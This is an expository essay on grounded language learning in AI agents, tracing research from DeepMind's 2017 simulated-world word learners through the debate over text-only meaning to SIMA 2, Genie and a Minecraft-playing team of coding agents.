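| Same name | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Same kind | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Goes with | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Earlier studies compared naming with questions like "goes with" and concluded that the bias was specific to naming. The "same kind" results count against that conclusion. In another experiment, three-year-olds relied more on shape when deciding which object came from the same factory than when deciding which was a gift from the same uncle. The factory an object came from is a better clue to its kind than the person who gave it.

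Diesendruck and Bloom present their results as evidence against associative learning, but they acknowledge that they did not investigate where the bias comes from. Their two-year-olds averaged two years and eight months, more than a year older than the children Smith and colleagues trained. Children might learn the bias from names in their second year and apply it to kinds in general by age two and a half. Diesendruck and Bloom consider this possible, though they prefer the simpler explanation that shape was a cue to kind all along.

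The agent shows that a system can acquire a preference for shape by learning associations from reward, without any prior belief about kinds. This does not settle the dispute, because it does not show that children acquire their preference in the same way. Researchers also cannot ask the agent for something "of the same kind" unless it first learns that phrase. In 2019, Hill and colleagues wrote that the human bias could be as much a product of experience as of children's default mechanisms. The 2020 paper more firmly supports the view that experience produces it. Both versions cite the greater frequency of shape words in the language environment of American children, but the later one adds no new experiment to justify its stronger wording.

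Hill and his colleagues propose that specialising in shape or colour leaves an agent with fewer possible meanings to consider for each new word, which may help explain why its vocabulary growth accelerates.

### Learning "not"

"Not" is harder to generalise than a colour or shape word. An agent can follow "red ladder" by looking for something that fits both words, but to follow "not ladder" it has to recognise what "ladder" refers to and then choose the other object.

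In an experiment that appears only in the 2017 version of their paper, Hill and colleagues trained an agent on words with and without "not". They left the negated form of some words out of training and later tested whether the agent understood it. The agent generalised poorly with a vocabulary of 12 words, but with 40 words, 20 of which it had seen in negated form, it averaged a reward of about 5. If it chose an object in every episode, it was right about 75% of the time, since $0.75\times10-0.25\times10=5$.

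The researchers think the agent learned each negated instruction as a list of the other objects, so that "not ladder" would mean "ball or chair or mug" and so on. Such a list is enough to earn the reward for every negation in training, but it does not help with a word the agent has never seen negated.

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues returned to negation in 2019 with a different agent, in a room built with the Unity game engine. They instructed the agent to find an object, such as a box, or to find something that was not a box. It always chose between two objects, so guessing would be right half the time. The team varied how many words the agent saw in negated form, and tested it on the negations of a fixed set of other words.

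| Words negated in training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new negations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

After training with six negated words, the agent did worse than chance on new ones, tending to go to the object it was supposed to avoid. In training it had received rewards for finding that object and had never had to avoid it, so it may have responded to the familiar noun and ignored "not". The team again suspected that the agent had learned lists instead of a general rule.

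Training on more negated words clearly helped the agent understand new negations, possibly because one rule that covers 100 words is easier to learn than a separate list for each. But even with 100 words, the agent got more than a fifth of the new negations wrong. Negation is therefore a useful counterexample to the near-perfect results that a similar agent achieved with new combinations of colour and shape. The 2017 and 2019 figures for 40 words are not directly comparable, because the worlds and tasks differed and the earlier agent encountered only 20 of its 40 words in negated form.

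### How the agent differs from an infant

Hill and colleagues list several ways in which their agent is a poor model of a child. It receives each word as a ready-made symbol, while an infant has to find the words in continuous speech, usually in sentences of several words. The agent also cannot learn a new name for an object from one or very few exposures (fast mapping), although later DeepMind agents could. The agent's world is visually much simpler than a child's.

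The agent is alone in its simulated world. A child can follow a speaker's gaze or work out what the speaker probably means, but the agent has nobody to observe, so it lacks one of the main ways people might solve Quine's problem.

The agent also learns mainly from explicit rewards for following instructions, repeated over many episodes. Hill and colleagues note that children often receive this kind of feedback in some cultures but rarely in others. Children still learn to talk where it is rare, so it cannot be essential to human word learning, even though this agent depended on it.

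## The case for grounding and the objections to it

Hermann and colleagues wanted more from their agent than a comparison with children. They expected people to rely increasingly on machines that act for them, and argued that such machines would have to relate language to the world and to actions. Spelled out, the case for teaching words in a simulated world has four premises:

1. People will instruct machines in ordinary language, so the machines must connect words to perception and action.
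2. Neither hand-written rules nor text alone supplies that connection.
3. Acting in a simulated world can supply it.
4. An agent that learns this way also copes better with instructions it has never met.

### Instructions in ordinary language

People now give machines instructions in ordinary language every day, but not all of these machines need perception. A program that summarises contracts or corrects spreadsheets has to act, but it doesn't need to see or walk. The argument for grounding applies to robots, game characters and anything else that has to find an object before fetching it.

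Even for a robot, the argument does not establish how the connection should be learned. The robot could learn "ladder" by fetching ladders from the start, as the 2017 agents did, or it could learn the word from text and pictures first and learn to fetch later. Much of the disagreement since 2017 is about this order.

### What text leaves out

Winograd's SHRDLU had already shown how little a program can learn when a programmer writes its word meanings by hand. Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument that text is not enough either. In *Climbing towards NLU*, they hold that a system trained only on form (the observable side of language, such as strings of letters) "has a priori no way to learn meaning".

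Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, retell the main illustration used to argue for grounding. An octopus eavesdrops on two people's conversation until it can use their words correctly. It then has to pick out a coconut from several objects. It knows which words tend to accompany "coconut", but this doesn't help, because it has never connected any of those words with an object.

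Although Hill had spent years training agents to find objects, he rejected Bender and Koller's conclusion. He and the psychologist Steven Piantadosi object that it assumes, without showing, that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and the thing it picks out. People understand "justice", though it has no visible referent, and "perpetual motion machine", though no such machine can exist. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass or exist only online, so nobody can have learned the concept by surveying the things it refers to. Roughly, a stamp is whatever people pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. On this view, a word's meaning lies mainly in such relations to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. Text contains evidence of these relations because people who had the concepts wrote it, much as the moon's movements contain evidence of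 gravity.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes another reply, by Mandelkern and Linzen. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because their community has a history of using the name. A language model trained on that community's writing might acquire the ability to refer to things in the same way. Researchers have not settled the matter. The survey cites a 2022 poll in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

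Both replies are about whether a model's words mean anything, and neither explains how the octopus could find the coconut. In the DeepMind papers, by contrast, a word counted as grounded when the agent could find the thing it named and act on it. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks some of the concept, such as what a coconut looks like. A model could have most of the meaning of "ladder" and still be unable to identify one.

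Researchers can measure how much a text-trained model is missing. Piantadosi and Hill cite one experiment in which a model trained on text recovered much of the geometry of colour space, and another in which language models needed only a few grounded examples to align their own structure with the real one. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, prompted text-only models to "see" or "hear" what a caption described. This brought the models' internal representations closer to those of networks trained on images or sound.

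*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu et al., 2025) compared models with people on about 4,400 words. The models resembled people most on qualities that have little to do with the senses, less on sensory qualities, and least on those involving bodily movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual qualities.

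Bender and Koller's claim is therefore too strong if it means that text carries no information about perception. But text carries less information about how things look and least about how to move, which a robot needs to know to fetch things. The result with a few grounded examples matters most for the DeepMind agents, which started from random weights and learned slowly, because a learner that already has the relations between words may need far fewer episodes.

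### Whether a simulated room counts as the world

The 2017 agents learned to connect words with objects by acting, but the objects and the words both came from a short, well-defined list. No instruction used the kind of improvised description a person might give, such as calling a ladder "that tall thing with the rungs".

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues concede in their 2019 paper that their agent's data "are not 'real'", and that their experiments do not directly reflect the challenges of robotics or human learning. In their Unity room, the agent lifts objects of every shape in much the same way. A white box appears around anything within reach, and a vertical line under a held object shows where it will land. They argue that a simulated room is still closer to life than the strings of abstract symbols from which researchers had long drawn conclusions about neural networks.

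The agent has grounded "ladder" in its simulated world, by the team's own standard. None of these experiments tested whether that learning would transfer, so that the agent could find a wooden ladder in a garage.

### Learning words without acting

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a network without a simulation or a reward. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, which provided about 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. The network learned to produce similar lists of numbers for a frame and an utterance that occurred together, and dissimilar lists for those that did not.

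They then gave the network a word such as "ball" and four images from the child's recordings. It chose the right image 62% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A copy trained on shuffled pairs of frames and utterances scored 27%, so the network had learned from what the child saw while hearing the words. The network scored 35% on pictures of isolated objects that looked unlike the child's surroundings.

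This method resembles the auxiliary objective that trained the 2017 agent to predict the instruction word from its view. The video experiment suggests that a model can learn to link nouns to how things look by pairing words with views, without any reward, even with real rooms and real speech.

Action is still relevant. The network learned without moving, but its recordings came from a child who chose what to approach, pick up and look at. Adults often talk about whatever a child is attending to, so the child's behaviour probably made the recordings easier to learn from. The network also cannot follow an instruction to fetch the ball. To do that, an agent has to learn the movements too, either from reward or by imitating people.

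### What situated experience adds to generalisation

If nouns can be learned from video, the case for a situated agent depends more on generalisation. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues tested generalisation in 2019 by setting equivalent tasks in different worlds.

One task involved "put" instructions. The agent learned to lift ten objects but to put only three of them on a bed. The researchers then told it to put the other seven there. In the 3D room, it had to find the object, pick it up, carry it over and drop it on the bed. In the flat version, it looked down on a grid of 9 by 9 squares, picked up an object by moving onto its square, and walked to the square with the bed. A third version kept the flat grid but showed the agent only the 5 by 5 squares around itself, so that it was always at the centre of its own view. The other task used colour-shape phrases like those of 2017. The researchers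 trained five copies of the agent in each condition:

| Accuracy on new instructions | Grid, fixed view | Grid, centred on the agent | 3D room |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put" instructions | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Colour-shape phrases | 0.91 | – | 0.97 |

The agent did significantly better on "put" instructions in the 3D room than in the fixed grid. But centring the grid view on the agent closed 0.20 of the 0.23 gap, without a third dimension or realistic objects. Control experiments indicated that this gain did not come from seeing less of the grid. The researchers' explanation is that an agent that always appears at the same point in its view has one less thing to work out and can reuse what it has learned more easily. For the colour-shape phrases, the difference between 0.91 and 0.97 was not significant ($p=0.20$), although five copies per condition would reveal only a large effect.

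The number of objects may matter more than the kind of world. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues had limited the 3D room to ten objects to match the grid. In a similar "put" task with more objects, the agent scored above 90% on new combinations.

Another experiment compared the agent with a classifier that had almost the same network. The classifier received a still image of two objects and a phrase such as "find a red ball", and had to answer "left" or "right". The agent started from the same view but could walk up to the objects. On new phrases the agent scored 1.00 and the classifier 0.80. This is the largest advantage for situated learning among the colour-shape tests, but it has more than one possible cause. The agent saw each object from many distances and angles, whereas the classifier saw one distant snapshot. The researchers compare the extra views to data augmentation, which enlarges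 a training set with altered copies of its images. Training a classifier on recordings of the agent's walks would show whether controlling the movement helps beyond providing those extra views.

They also tested whether the regular wording of the instructions caused the generalisation. In a grid with two types of object, one agent was told which type to collect, and another had to find out by collecting one. Both did well above chance with new combinations of colour and shape, and the gap between them shrank with training. Language was therefore not the only source of the generalisation, and perhaps not an important one.

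Together, these results support a narrower premise than the one Hermann and colleagues needed. A network generalises better when it sees many objects, each from many angles, and when its view is centred on the agent. A simulated 3D world provides all three conditions, but a good collection of video might too.

### Hill's position from 2020 to 2024

Hill's own later work moved away from agents that learn language from scratch. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (2020), Hill, Mokra and colleagues gave an agent BERT, a language network that Google had already trained on large amounts of text, before training the agent in the simulator. They did this because learning from reward takes so many episodes that an agent could never meet the full variety of human phrasing that way. The agent practised only on commands that the simulator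 composed from templates, but it then followed instructions that people had phrased in their own words, well above chance and without further training.

*Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (2020), by Hill, Tieleman and colleagues, presented an agent capable of fast mapping, which the earlier agents lacked. The agent's memory stored what it saw together with the words it read at that moment. It approached an unfamiliar object, read "This is a dax", and could then obey "Put the dax on the bed" in the same episode. It had learned "put" and "bed" slowly, over many episodes, and "dax" from one exposure. It gained the ability to learn words quickly through slow training in which the names of objects kept changing, so that only an agent that remembered the latest name could earn the reward.

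In the same year, McClelland, Hill and colleagues published *Placing language in an integrated understanding system*, which treats language as one part of a system for understanding and communicating about situations. They admired the language models of the time, especially their use of attention, which lets a network weigh each word against the others in its context. But they objected that most of these models dealt only with language and could not remember earlier situations that fell outside a fixed span of text.

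Hill's 2022 paper with Piantadosi defends models trained on text and calls reference an optional part of meaning. But it also cites the 2020 McClelland paper for the view that agency and a human-like perceptual environment "may lead to the richest, most human-like understanding of language in machines". In *Why transformers are obviously good models of language* (2024), Hill argues that the success of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, is circumstantial evidence for the linguistic theories they resemble. Hill adds that stopping these models from asserting falsehoods may require far more grounding in a world, and again cites the McClelland paper.

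The positions in these texts are compatible, and none of the texts reports a change of mind. A model that has only read about ladders may already have part of the word's meaning, but a machine that fetches things still has to connect words to the world, as the 2017 paper argued. The starting point did change, from random weights to a network trained on text.

Hill also consistently favoured building in little by hand. He attributed generalisation in the 2019 experiments to the agent's environment, not to special machinery for combining symbols. In *The Bittersweet Lesson* (Hill, 2024), an essay about network design, he argues that a good general model will learn any pattern an expert can spot in the data, so it needs no built-in bias towards that pattern.

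### Language first, virtual worlds second

DeepMind has since tried both orders on a much larger scale. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in a range of commercial video games. Its vision was pretrained, but it learned language from scratch, using recordings of gameplay paired with written descriptions of what the players did. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), which announced the next version, reports that the first learned more than 600 skills, including "climb the ladder".

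The technical report *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a new agent built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, which had already been trained on text and images. The team trained the model on recorded play, mixed with some of Gemini's original kind of data to preserve its other abilities, and then on tasks with a reward. SIMA 2 sees only the screen and acts through a virtual keyboard and mouse. The report lists Hill as a team member and is dedicated to the memory of Hill and Fabio Pardo.

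SIMA 2's average success rate in the games it trained on was about double that of SIMA 1, and close to that of experienced human players under the same time limits. In Minecraft, which neither agent had trained on, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, and SIMA 1 did so in two. People new to the game succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of these tasks. The team advises caution in comparing the agents with people, who more often ran out of time, whereas the agents failed because they explored poorly.

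The most useful comparison is with Gemini before training in virtual worlds. The small version on which SIMA 2 is based succeeded at 3.2% of tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts, so text and images had not taught them to act. But these scores do not measure whether Gemini understood the words, because a model can understand the word "campfire" and still be unable to steer towards one with a mouse.

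SIMA 2's behaviour suggests that Gemini understood many words before it learned to act on them. The team trained SIMA 2 to act on English instructions only, yet it also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin. Told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it worked out that this meant the red one. SIMA 1 was limited to the vocabulary in its recordings, but once SIMA 2 had learned to act, it could use words it knew only from pretraining, without having to ground each one through action. However, the two agents differ in more than their language training, and Gemini had also learned from pictures, so SIMA 2 doesn't show that learning from text alone is enough.

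Learning to act did not improve the model's reasoning. After training, SIMA 2 scored lower than the original Gemini model by a relative 15% on a mathematics benchmark, 20% on science questions and 8% on programming. But these tests barely measure understanding of concrete words such as "ladder", where experience of a world would be most likely to help.

In a further experiment, Gemini also provided the reward. It set SIMA 2 tasks in ASKA, a Viking survival game absent from its training, and scored videos of the attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, SIMA 2's success rate rose from under a quarter to 100%, by Gemini's scoring. In 2017 the software could issue rewards because it had a record of which object was the ladder. Gemini had to recognise from the video whether the agent had put out a campfire, so what it had learned from text and images now helped the agent learn how to act.

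More simulated worlds are now available as well. Genie 3, a DeepMind model, generates interactive scenes from a text description or an image, and *Genie 3* (Ball and Spencer) presents it as a way to train agents in an unlimited range of simulated environments. After the SIMA Team's agent practised in generated city scenes, it also improved on most tasks in generated natural landscapes. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, October 2026) announced a successor with sound, more advanced physics and natural human motion. With such models, agents are no longer limited to 40 shapes in a few rooms. But it is also harder to say what an agent's words are grounded in, because a network predicts the scenes and the agent can learn the network's mistakes.

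### Minecraft without pixels

The games researcher Julian Togelius calls playing in real time from the screen alone "hard mode" in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four copies of a general-purpose coding agent into a new Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents played without seeing the game, by writing short programs for Mineflayer, a software library that controls a player, and reading the text that came back. They won after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

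The agents already knew a great deal about Minecraft from their training data and were not trained further for the game, but they still had to learn from experience. After a monster's fireball destroyed a pile of items they had dropped, they wrote a rule for the whole team. The dragon kept recovering its health because ten crystals were healing it. Ordinary guides to the game explain this, but the team began to act on it only about 21 hours in. These agents learned from language before they learned from experience, and they stored the lessons of experience as written notes and reusable code.

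| System | Language before acting | How it learned to act | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 agents | None | Reward, usually with prediction tasks | Pixels |
| SIMA 1 | None | Recorded human play | Pixels |
| SIMA 2 | Gemini's pretraining | Recorded human play, then reward | Pixels |
| Minecraft team | Gemini's pretraining | No training for this game; notes and code during play | Text from a software library |

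The run shows that a model can use knowledge gained mostly from reading to act purposefully for a day. It is weaker evidence about grounding, because the agents did not have to perceive their surroundings themselves. The Mineflayer library lists exactly which blocks and creatures are nearby, including blocks hidden behind solid rock, and its pathfinding add-on plans the walking. Much like SHRDLU, the agents worked from ready-made labels. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder. They also report only one run, on the Easy setting, so it is unclear how often such a team would succeed.
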